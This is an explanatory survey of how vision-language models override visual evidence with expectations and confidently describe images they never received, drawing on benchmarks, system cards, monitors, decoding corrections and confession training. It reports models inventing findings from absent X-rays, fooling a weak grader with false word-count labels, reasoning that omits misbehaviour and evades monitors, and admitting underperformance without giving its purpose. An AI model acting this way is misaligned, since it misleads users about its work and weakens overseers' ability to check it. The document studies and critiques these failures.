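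The file that holds the dog picture contains information about the fifth leg, since a good enough program could find the leg there, but the file has no beliefs. A probe's success is stronger evidence about the model when the probe is simple, because a simple probe can compute less on its own. Even then, the information may not affect what the model does. In the scan case, a probe could almost certainly detect that there were no image patches, but that wouldn't show that the model had concluded that the X-ray was missing.

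Internal support for an answer can also come from the wrong source. *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that mentions toothbrushes when describing a picture of a bathroom that has none. The word can get strong internal support because it suits the scene or follows naturally from the words already written. Researchers who find "five" inside a model similarly need to show that it came from the legs.

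A person's beliefs normally guide what they say, infer and do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is hard to tell what a model believes, even with access to its behaviour. They point out that to show a model is saying something it knows is false, one must first establish that it believes the opposite.

A prompt can change a model's belief instead of revealing it. When researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think its belief about itself had really changed. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Likewise, a model that says "four", and then "five" when the user tells it to look carefully, may have changed its mind, so the later answer doesn't prove that it believed "five" all along.

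Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also distinguish a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the listener thinks. Their example of a conditioned response is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has got it into the garden before. A model could have learned to say "four" about dogs in much the same way, without any belief about what the user will conclude.

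### Three readings of the findings

The experiments leave room for at least three accounts of a model that registers five legs and answers "four".

| Reading | Inside the model | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed belief | The model settles on five, but a later step produces "four" | Its other behaviour follows five |
| Unused information | Some activations carry the fifth leg, but the computation that produces the answer barely draws on them | Its other behaviour follows four, unless a new task makes it use the legs |
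| Failed readout | The model tries to use the evidence but can't turn it into a number | It still miscounts when it no longer expects four |

Only a suppressed belief would support the claim that the model says something it doesn't believe. The true count appears early in the models El-Shangiti and colleagues studied, which looks like suppression, but they didn't show that this count guided anything else the models did. The steering results for coloured objects, and the many errors in which probes found the evidence, fit better with information that the model holds but doesn't use. The trouble with dots and unnamed shapes looks like failed readout.

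Different models may also fail in different ways. In Vo and colleagues' test with a hint about the legs, GPT-4.1 seemed to have been neglecting information it could use, while o4-mini kept miscounting, which suggests that it either read the image poorly or could not turn what it had encoded into a correct count.

### Tests that could tell them apart

To look for a suppressed belief, researchers could take a model that has said a five-legged dog has four legs and give it other tasks that depend on the number, such as marking each paw, saying how many boots the dog needs, or betting on the count. If it used five in all of these, that would suggest it believes the dog has five legs despite having answered "four". Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes if its answers stay consistent when the wording changes, but not if the model is keeping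 up a lie.

A bet can also measure how much probability a model assigns to each number. Suppose a correct bet on four earns one point and a correct bet on five earns three. If the model assigns 90% probability to four and 10% to five, its expected score is 0.9 points for four and 0.3 for five, so it should choose four. A model that internally assigns five the higher probability should choose five even when both bets earn the same. The larger reward for five might hint that something is unusual, so researchers would need to offer the same bets on ordinary dogs for comparison.

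The main problem with all these tests is that a new task may prompt the model to examine the image again. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave leading models real photographs that contained misleading objects, and found that a cue about how to count raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 points. The models could evidently count in the right way but didn't do so unprompted. If a model put a mark on each of the dog's five paws, this would show that the evidence was available to it, but not that it had already used that evidence to reach a view. A model's own account of how it examined an image is no more reliable, since *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so.

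Telling a model it is wrong has a similar drawback, because the correction is new information. El-Shangiti and colleagues told models that their count was definitely wrong and asked again. On one set of pictures, this raised one model's accuracy from 35% to 51% but lowered another's from 27% to 24%.

Combining these tests with steering would give a clearer answer. Researchers could find the pattern that represents "five" while the model answers "four", remove it, and see whether the paw marks, the boots and the bets change. If they all shifted towards four, the pattern had been functioning much like a belief. If nothing changed, the probe had probably found information that the model wasn't using. The experiments described here didn't include this test, so they show that models can register evidence their answers contradict, but not that the models believe it.

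## What an answer implies when the input is missing

A model that describes an X-ray it never received can't have misread it. The best excuse for miscounting the dog's legs, that an expectation outweighed an unclear visual reading, doesn't apply because there was no visual reading. Even if the diagnosis happens to be right, the report falsely implies that the diagnosis came from an X-ray. Whether the model noticed that the X-ray was missing remains in dispute, as does how strongly a particular answer implies that the model looked at one.

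### Two hundred questions without pictures

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 to measure how often models answer in this way. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. Every question asks about a picture that isn't provided. The researchers sent each question as plain text through developer APIs, with no other instructions. If a question could make sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image."

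GPT-5 then checked each response for any mention of a missing image and any sign of uncertainty. A response with neither counted as a "mirage", the researchers' word for a confident description of an absent image. The leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

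This rate could be too low because it leaves out responses that describe an absent X-ray but add that the model isn't sure, even though they still imply that the model looked at one. It could also be too high because GPT-5 wasn't instructed to check whether a response described a picture, so a confident general answer would count as a mirage too.

Many of the answers clearly imply that the model saw an image, though none was provided. Gemini-3-Pro read a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, and both listed the microscopic features one would expect. Two Gemini models transcribed the same non-existent note, one as a reminder to check the date on the milk and the other as an apology from someone who was "just not strong enough".

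Mirages became more common when the researchers told the models to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models then produced them 90% to 100% of the time. Developers often give such instructions because they improve answers about real pictures. The instructions presuppose that there is visual evidence, though one might also expect them to make a model check it.

The models acknowledged missing images more often in their makers' own chat apps, which Asadi and colleagues attribute to safeguards there. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to a question removed that advantage. However, that line is a false statement about the input, in a format that software uses when an image is present. Whoever wrote it shares the blame for the model's belief that an image exists, but the line gives the model no reason to report a specific finding, such as a shadow on the left lung.

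### Why the invented findings lean towards disease

To see what models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They made each request 200 times without an image, but always said that one was attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

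The researchers call this a bias towards pathology. It may also be a reasonable prior applied to the wrong population. Doctors who publish a medical image with a diagnosis usually choose one that shows a disease, so a model that learned from published images would expect disease in the next one. But most worried patients who photograph a mole have a harmless one.

Shanahan and colleagues suggested that a model is making things up if it gives widely different answers to the same input. By that test, Gemini-3-Pro, whose diagnoses varied widely, made up its findings and had no settled false belief about the patient. It could still have had a settled belief that an image was attached, especially since it was told so in the prompt. So a report can combine an honest mistake about the attachment with findings the model had no basis for believing.

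### High scores with no images

Models can also score well on tests of visual understanding without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six widely used benchmarks, first with their images or video frames and then without. Without the visuals, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

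GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, without the images. That is 43.9%, or about two thirds of the 65.5% it scored with them. Part of that score is luck, since choosing at random among five options would score about 20%. The model scored 23.9 points above that level without images and 45.5 points above it with them, so it kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

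The published counts also contradict the researchers' claim that, in every case, a model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

Some of the remaining accuracy is legitimate, because medical questions often describe symptoms that make one diagnosis more likely than others. Some also comes from the tests themselves. Gemini-3-Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned patterns in that benchmark's questions or that some of them were in its training data.

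The most extreme result came from a model that can't accept images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations could pass for those of a system that had seen the X-rays.

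This result clearly shows that a model's answers can be accurate without coming from the source its explanations imply. Whenever this small text model explains an answer by what an X-ray shows, the explanation is wrong about where the answer came from, even when the answer is right. The result doesn't show that the model can diagnose patients better than a radiologist, because the radiologists were reading X-rays, while the model was trained on 100,000 questions with the same hidden regularities as the test.

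A model that can answer questions without their images may still use the images when it gets them. The researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On what remained of MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, the models still scored 67% to 73% with the images. They must have used the images, because each had answered these questions wrongly from the text alone. But on the microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Removing correctly guessed questions was bound to lower the scores somewhat, but a score below chance suggests that the wording was still pulling the model towards wrong answers when it had the image, much as an expectation of four legs does with the dog.

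### Why scores fell when the model knew it was guessing

When GPT-5.1 had to answer without the image, it was less accurate if told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues added a passage to its instructions in which they said that the image had been removed, told the model to "take your best guess based on your knowledge", and asked it to write down its reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

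The researchers conclude that the model has at least two ways of working. It reasons cautiously from the question when it treats its answer as a guess. When it answers as if an image were present, it makes up a plausible one, drawing on associations and patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise leaves unused. This may improve its answers.

The added passage did more than state that the image was missing, and its other contents could also explain the drop. The word "guess" may have led the model to put in less effort. "Based on your knowledge" may have steered it towards medical facts and away from quirks of the test that raise scores. Having to write a reason may also have changed its choices. The original instructions told the model to answer from the image and select exactly one option, so they had already discouraged it from pointing out that the image was missing.

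The two readings have different implications for honesty. If the model works differently when it assumes an image, then it probably did assume one, and its unprompted answers rest on a false belief, or something like one. If the wording caused the drop, the model may have registered the missing image both times and done what each prompt asked. To test which reading is right, researchers could keep the instructions identical, including the request for a reason, and vary only the sentence about the image. Asadi and colleagues accept that their account of the mechanism is an inference that still needs testing.

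On either reading, GPT-5.1 scored higher when nobody mentioned that the image was missing. This adds to the incentive that ordinary grading already gives models to guess.

### Training models to admit the gap

OpenAI tried to reverse that incentive by rewarding GPT-5 for admitting it couldn't complete a task. Its engineers created such tasks by deleting something essential from a request, such as the image a question was about, by disabling tools, or by adding obstacles to coding work.

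OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often models answered deceptively. The rate fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5. It also fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken and from 47% to 17% on coding tasks. These tests closely resemble GPT-5's training. On AbstentionBench, which contains many kinds of unanswerable question, the share that the model correctly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%. The training may therefore have taught GPT-5 to recognise particular gaps more than to admit gaps in general.

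The improvement with images didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, released later that year.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
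| Adversarial prompts based on real use | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Real use of ChatGPT | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI found that the failures with missing charts came partly from prompts with strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer". Saying that the chart was missing would have broken the required format, and GPT-5.2 followed the format instead. This explains the difference of about 35 percentage points between its results with strict and lenient prompts, but not why it still attempted an answer more than half the time when lenient prompts left it freer to explain. That was 20 points more often than GPT-5.1.

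These figures aren't directly comparable with the 9% for GPT-5, which is the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured whether the model attempted an answer at all, so even "no chart came through, but four would be typical" might count against it. Some of the apparent decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may come from this change in measurement.

Deception in real use fell sharply over the same period, presumably because few users ask about missing charts. A good average can hide failures in a rare situation, as with the thousand dogs.

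The results for broken tools may help show whether models notice missing input. A failed search returns an error message that the model can read, whereas a missing image leaves nothing in the input. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did much better with broken tools than with missing charts, as one would expect if models often overlook missing input. But GPT-5 did about equally well on both, so training may matter more than the kind of input that is missing.

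### Whether a bare number claims to come from looking

Suppose a user asks how many lines a chart shows and adds "Only output an integer", but the chart is missing from the input. The model replies "4". One could argue that this answer makes no claim about its source, since the model didn't say it saw the chart and the required format didn't allow it to say otherwise.

The context implies that the number came from the chart. If a manager asks an employee to text the reading on a gas meter, "just the number", the manager will take any number that comes back as a reading. An employee who found no meter wouldn't send a typical figure and blame the instruction, because the manager assumed there was a meter and would obviously want to know that there wasn't. Likewise, the user asked for an integer because they thought the model had the chart.

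The implication is weaker when the recipient expects guesses, as in a multiple-choice exam. Most of the benchmark runs without images resemble such an exam because the prompts required the model to choose one option, so a letter is poor evidence of dishonesty. The integer is more troubling when a program collects the answers, because the program may store "4" beside genuine measurements with nothing to tell them apart.

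When the chart is missing, a bare "4" is easier to excuse than "The chart shows four lines" because it only implies that the answer came from the chart. It is easier still to excuse if the model was given strict format instructions. But those instructions are only a partial excuse, because a model can still decline to answer. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about equally often under strict and lenient format requirements, and it declined about two thirds of the time even when the format left no room for declining.

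### Later tests by the laboratories

OpenAI has since changed what it measures. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates deception rates from prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and the card's alignment section reports no test with missing images. Some rates were higher than the previous model's and others were lower. OpenAI believes an apparent increase in fabricated facts may be an artefact of how it removed personal details from the conversations.

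OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra and nearly sixteen times as often as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions its products use to discourage this behaviour, so users of those products may see fewer failures.

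This tests what an answer implies about its source better than counting attempted answers does. A model can pass by answering from memory, as long as it says the search didn't work. The user then gets whatever the model knows and can judge how far to trust it.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports scores on two tests for what Anthropic calls input hallucination. On the test involving capabilities the model lacks, such as a tool it doesn't have, Mythos Preview scored 84.8% and the best earlier Claude model scored 61.8%. On the test involving missing context, the scores were 93.8% and 80.8%. Earlier models had often written out both a command and its supposed result, as if they had used a database or run a program. Mythos Preview responded that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative.

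These scores appear to be shares of acceptable responses. If so, Mythos Preview still failed about one time in sixteen when context was missing and about one time in seven when it lacked a capability. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the model underlying Claude Fable 5.1 invented inputs less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

### What reasoning traces show about noticing

Suppose a model writes "there is no image, but I'll describe a typical X-ray" in its private reasoning, then tells the user "the X-ray shows a shadow". The model has clearly noticed that the image is missing and concealed this from the user. If its reasoning also describes a shadow on the left lung, the answer matches the reasoning, and only the implied claim to have examined an X-ray is false.

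Asadi and colleagues found that when models answered without images, their reasoning usually described visual details that would have led to the chosen answer, and looked no different from reasoning about real pictures. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that the models knew the image was missing and hid that fact.

But the same finding is also a reason to doubt that the models' stated reasoning shows how they reached their answers. The correct answers must have come from the wording of the question, general knowledge or patterns in the benchmark, yet the reasoning often mentioned none of these and cited details of an image that didn't exist. If the reasoning misdescribes how the models reached an answer, it may also leave out that they detected the image was missing.

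Newer models give more reason for caution. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra not to think about a history question in its reasoning, the model wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. This shows that a model can reach an answer without writing down anything related to it, though it isn't an example of spontaneous concealment because Astra was following instructions. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning. So if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a missing image, that is only weak evidence that the model failed to notice, although a mention is good evidence that it did.

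This limits what automatic monitoring can establish. OpenAI used a monitor to read the reasoning behind a large sample of real conversations, and the monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses by o3 and 2.1% by GPT-5. In a separate check, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. Such a monitor can catch deception when the reasoning mentions that the input is missing but the answer hides it. If the reasoning describes an invented chart as confidently as the answer does, the monitor also needs information about whether the model received a chart.

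GPT-5.2's reasoning would be especially informative where it answered with only an integer. OpenAI describes the model as facing a tension between following instructions and abstaining, which suggests that it knew the chart was missing and chose to follow the format anyway. But OpenAI quotes no reasoning that shows this, and the rates would look the same if strict instructions had instead made the model less likely to notice the missing chart.

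### Deception, hallucination or mirage

The laboratories run similar tests but give the failures different names. OpenAI counts an answer about a missing chart as deception. Anthropic calls it a hallucination when a model invents an input, although *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists those results alongside honesty measures such as MASK, which puts models under pressure to lie. Asadi and colleagues reject the term "hallucination" because a mirage may contain no false detail about the patient.

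| | Name for the failure | What the name emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deception | What the answer conveys about the model's work |
| Anthropic | Input hallucination | What the model treats as part of its input |
| Asadi and colleagues | Mirage | The false assumption behind the whole answer |

Both laboratories mainly check whether the model acknowledges that the image is missing or answers anyway. None of these tests measures whether the model knew the image was missing, although "deception" suggests that it did and "hallucination" that it didn't.

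OpenAI's own use of its label involves some assumptions about intention. In some of the coding tasks, the request didn't match the code GPT-5.2 was given, and the model tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign, because the model made a good-faith attempt and didn't falsely claim success. One could say something similar about a model that outputs an integer because the user demanded one. But the user can see that the program is new, whereas they can't tell from the integer that the chart was missing.

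In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gives two reasons for treating deception of users as a special concern. A model that misrepresents its work is harder to supervise, and the behaviour may indicate a wider tendency to put finishing a task above other considerations. The first reason applies to the missing X-ray whatever the model believed, because a doctor who thinks the model has read the X-ray has no reason to send it again. The second depends more on whether the model noticed that the X-ray was missing. If it didn't, its report is evidence of poor checking, but much weaker evidence of what it would do to finish a task.

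## Whether a model can be brought to report what it was shown

Blaming a speaker for carelessness assumes that the speaker could have done better. The obvious test is to ask a model to take more care, but when Vo and colleagues told models to double-check, their accuracy on altered pictures rose by less than three points. Other methods help more, but most are things a developer does to a model, so their success is better evidence of what the developer could have done than of what the model could have done unaided. These methods also worsen performance, mainly on ordinary pictures, where the model's expectation was right.

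### Comparing a picture with a spoiled copy

If noise hides most of a picture, a model's answer depends more on what it expects. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed this with a black banana. As they added noise to the picture, "black" became less probable and models favoured the usual colours, such as yellow and green. The scores for a noisy picture are therefore a rough guide to the model's prior, and visual contrastive decoding subtracts them:

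new score = (1 + a) × score with the original picture − a × score with the distorted picture

Leng and colleagues normally set a to 1. NoLan's formula has the same form but leaves the picture out instead of distorting it.

Suppose we show a model a clear picture of the five-legged dog. "Four" scores 3.0 with either version of the picture, because its score doesn't depend on the legs shown. "Five" scores 2.5 with the clear picture and 0.5 with the distorted one, so the model would normally answer "four". With a = 1, "four" gets 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 and "five" gets 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the answer changes to "five".

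Now suppose the user's own photograph is blurred and shows an ordinary dog, with a shadow that looks a little like a leg.

| Picture | Answer | Score with original | Score with distorted copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, five legs | Four | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clear, five legs | Five | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Blurred, four legs | Four | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Blurred, four legs | Five | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

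The correction changes the answer to "five" here too, but this time the original answer was right. Differences between the scores are natural logarithms of odds, so the expectation favours four by about 12 to 1 and the blurred photograph favours five by about 4.5 to 1. Combined, they favour four by nearly 3 to 1, as the scores did before the correction. Like NoLan, the method counts the photograph twice, which raises its odds for five from 4.5 to 1 to about 20 to 1, enough to outweigh the expectation.

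Leng and colleagues noted that subtracting the scores a model gives with a distorted picture can also penalise grammar and common sense, because the model still has both when the picture is distorted. They therefore excluded any candidate whose probability with the original picture was less than a tenth of the leading candidate's. This prevents absurd answers, but it also preserves confident mistakes. If a model chooses only between "four" and "five" and gives "four" a probability above about 91%, the rule excludes "five", so the correction can't change the answer.

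The method improved results on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects, by up to 7.4 points on a measure that combines precision and recall. Some of that gain may have little to do with reading the image more accurately. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCOR* that the cut-off alone accounted for part of the improvement in such tests, and that visual contrastive decoding made one model say "yes" more often whether or not the object was there. They then gave models 2,000 photographs, each with five possible objects to choose from, and compared the scores before any cut-off. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the method corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Raising a to 3 lowered accuracy to 63.3%.

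The correction helps only if distorting the picture lowers the right answer's score more than the wrong one's, and on this model that happened for fewer than half of the questions. A method called AvisC alters the model's visual representations instead of adding noise to the picture. Its alteration lowered the right answer's score more on 98.3% of the questions, and the method raised accuracy to 83.1%. So the problem may be more with using noise as a stand-in for the prior than with subtraction itself.

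### Correcting only when picture and expectation conflict

A better correction would leave the ordinary dog alone. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, tried to build one, which they call selective prior calibration. It scores each possible answer with the picture and again without it, then subtracts a multiple of the second score from the first:

corrected score = score with the picture − λ × score without it

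A λ of 0.5 ranks the answers the same way as the earlier formula with a = 1, if the distorted copy and the missing picture give the same scores. Here, though, a small function computes λ for each case from 13 features of the scores, such as how far the top answer leads and whether the two sets of scores agree. The researchers fitted this function to 70 pairs of pictures, each with an unusual scene and its ordinary counterpart, so that it also learned from ordinary pictures, where too strong a correction would produce wrong answers.

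The method replaces the model's original answer only if the answer with the highest corrected score leads by a set margin and the scores fit one of two patterns. In the first, the model favours different answers with and without the picture, and the correction selects the one it favours with the picture. In the second, the model favours the same answer with and without the picture, as with "four" in the worked example, but the subtraction gives a different answer the highest score.

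Chen, Hu and Luo tested the method on another 230 pairs covering counts, colours, materials and relations between things. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B, unusual pictures | Qwen3-VL-32B, ordinary pictures | LLaVA-1.6-34B, unusual pictures | LLaVA-1.6-34B, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | −0.9 | 0.0 | +2.6 | −1.7 |
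| NoLan | +4.8 | −1.7 | +11.7 | −3.5 |
| Selective prior calibration | +7.8 | +0.4 | +7.0 | −0.4 |

NoLan corrected more of LLaVA's errors on unusual pictures than selective prior calibration did, but with these figures it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the pictures are unusual. For selective prior calibration the break-even point is about 5%, though this is uncertain because it depends on a loss of 0.4 points, which is one picture out of 230. Selective prior calibration also had little effect on other questions, changing 17 of 9,000 answers on POPE, while NoLan changed 572.

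The gains look much larger on yes-or-no questions, at 22.2 points for Qwen and 23.9 for LLaVA, but these are less trustworthy. The right answer was usually "no" for unusual pictures and "yes" for ordinary ones, so anything that pushed a model towards "no" would make it seem to read unusual pictures more accurately. Chen, Hu and Luo checked this by reversing the order of the two claims in each question. The correction then lowered LLaVA's accuracy on unusual pictures by 14.6 points in cases where the model, without seeing the picture, had no consistent preference for the ordinary answer.

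On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen still got about a quarter of the unusual pictures wrong after the correction. The method also needs a fixed list of answers, access to the model's probabilities and new training pairs for each model, so it can't yet help someone who asks a chatbot about a dog in an open conversation. Like NoLan, it doesn't help when a model is asked about an X-ray it never received.

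The errors it repairs suggest, as NoLan's repairs did, that the model gave the picture too little weight. They are weaker evidence that the model was careless, because a program makes the repair by running the model twice and doing arithmetic on the results. Nobody has shown that the model could have made the same adjustment by trying harder.

### Confessing in a separate report

Another approach leaves the answer as it is and trains the model to admit what was wrong with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, writes a report after its main answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grading model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model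 that cheated can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

In OpenAI's example, a model was asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the true counts were different, and this fooled a grader that was bad at counting. When asked for a report, the model admitted that it had missed the word counts. As training against this weak grader continued, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the letters, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

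*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still admit it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so, which is easy to check. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than lying.

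OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all responses, so the share of failures that went unconfessed would be higher. If a model misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for instance, it would have left more than a fifth of its failures unconfessed.

According to OpenAI, nearly all the failures that models didn't confess to happened because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise expect confessions to work best for flagrant and intentional misbehaviour. A model that misperceived the dog would therefore confess to nothing, and its report would be honest but useless. It would have something to confess if it had registered five legs and suppressed the count. But an admission wouldn't prove that the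 model knew at the time, because the request for a confession may have made it look again.

The missing X-ray suits the method better. "Describe the attached X-ray" contains a condition that both the model and a grader can check afterward. But the report has to include that condition, and Barak and colleagues note that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out what nobody thought to ask. In a later comparison of reports before and after training, they found that the trained model was generally more likely to admit a failure outright than to say it was unsure. On a test of deliberate underperformance, though, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to avoid a consequence.

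Asking a model about a particular answer is also different from asking what it tends to do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models predicted they would behave in a described situation with how they actually behaved. When the researchers asked directly, the correlation averaged 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. A hospital that asks a model whether it ever describes scans it was not given should therefore give little weight to a "no". It would learn far more by sending the model some questions without scans.

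A confession also comes after the model's answer. Someone who has already read "the X-ray shows a shadow" is helped only if the product requests the confession and displays it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

### Recording the evidence before learning the context

Forensic examiners can't simply decide to ignore what they expect either, so forensic scientists control the order in which examiners learn things. In linear sequential unmasking, which Itiel Dror and other researchers set out in 2015, a fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may revise the description afterwards but must record the change and the reason. Facts irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession or a detective's opinion, are kept from the examiner for as long as possible.

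The FBI's mistake in the Madrid case shows why the order in which examiners look at prints matters. Its examiners found some of the details in the blurred print from Madrid only after seeing them in the suspect's clear one. The FBI later required examiners to finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

A developer could do something similar for the dog. In one pass, the model would see only the lower half of the picture and record how many separate limbs reach the ground, and where. In another, it would see the whole animal, the question and that record. If its final answer were "four" and the record listed five, the model would have to explain the difference. This might work, since hiding the rest of the picture improved accuracy in earlier tests.

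The comparison is limited because a model's expectations are in its parameters, so they can't be withheld the way a detective's story can be kept from an examiner. A paw in the crop may be enough to trigger them. People have the same problem on a smaller scale, since no procedure can hide from an examiner what fingerprints usually look like. The procedure does reliably provide a dated record that a later answer can't overwrite unnoticed.

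For the X-ray, the first entry in the record would be a list of the files that arrived, which ordinary software can write. If the list is empty, the program can stop or include that fact in the model's input before the model starts on a diagnosis.

### What developers ask for in writing

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, including by intentionally creating false impressions with technically true statements. It also asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. The constitution's examples of good professional conduct include doing careful work even if nobody will check it and being honest about what one did and didn't do.

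OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models not to make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would change the user's understanding. It also roughly ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified what models should do about false or unsupported premises. It revised the Spec again on 29 October. The notice of that revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists honesty and transparency among the five values that now organise the Spec.

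A prior override may break some of these rules and not others. The rules against deception mention intention, so answering "four" breaks them only if the model registered five legs and said four anyway, in a way that counts as intentional. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standards for expressing confidence can be applied without settling what the model believed. "Four, 99% sure" falls short of what Anthropic asks about calibration if the model's confidence on such pictures isn't justified, and it comes last in OpenAI's order of preference.

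Reporting on an X-ray that never arrived breaks more of the rules, and more clearly. OpenAI wants its models to handle false premises, such as a question about a missing X-ray. Saying "the X-ray shows a shadow" also misstates what the model did, which Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about. A model that sincerely assumed the X-ray was attached was arguably honest but mistaken, though it still wasn't working carefully.

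These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and a model's failure to follow them isn't by itself evidence of dishonesty. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its models didn't yet fully reflect the document, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented tests of how well models follow it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. But the documents do show that the developers expected better, so they can't defend an invented X-ray as the intended behaviour.

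### What good reports would look like

For the dog, a good report keeps what the picture shows apart from what dogs usually have:

> I count five legs in this picture: two at the front, two at the back, and one between them that reaches the ground. Dogs normally have four, so the picture may have been altered. I'm fairly sure of the count because I can see where each leg joins the body.

The positions let the user check the count, which matters because a model's account of how it looked may be as unreliable as its answer. The general fact about dogs is there too, but as a reason why the picture is surprising and not as a reason to change the number. If the model can't make out the legs, it should say something different:

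> I can't tell the legs apart well enough to count them. I'd guess four, but only because nearly all dogs have four. A closer picture of the legs would help.

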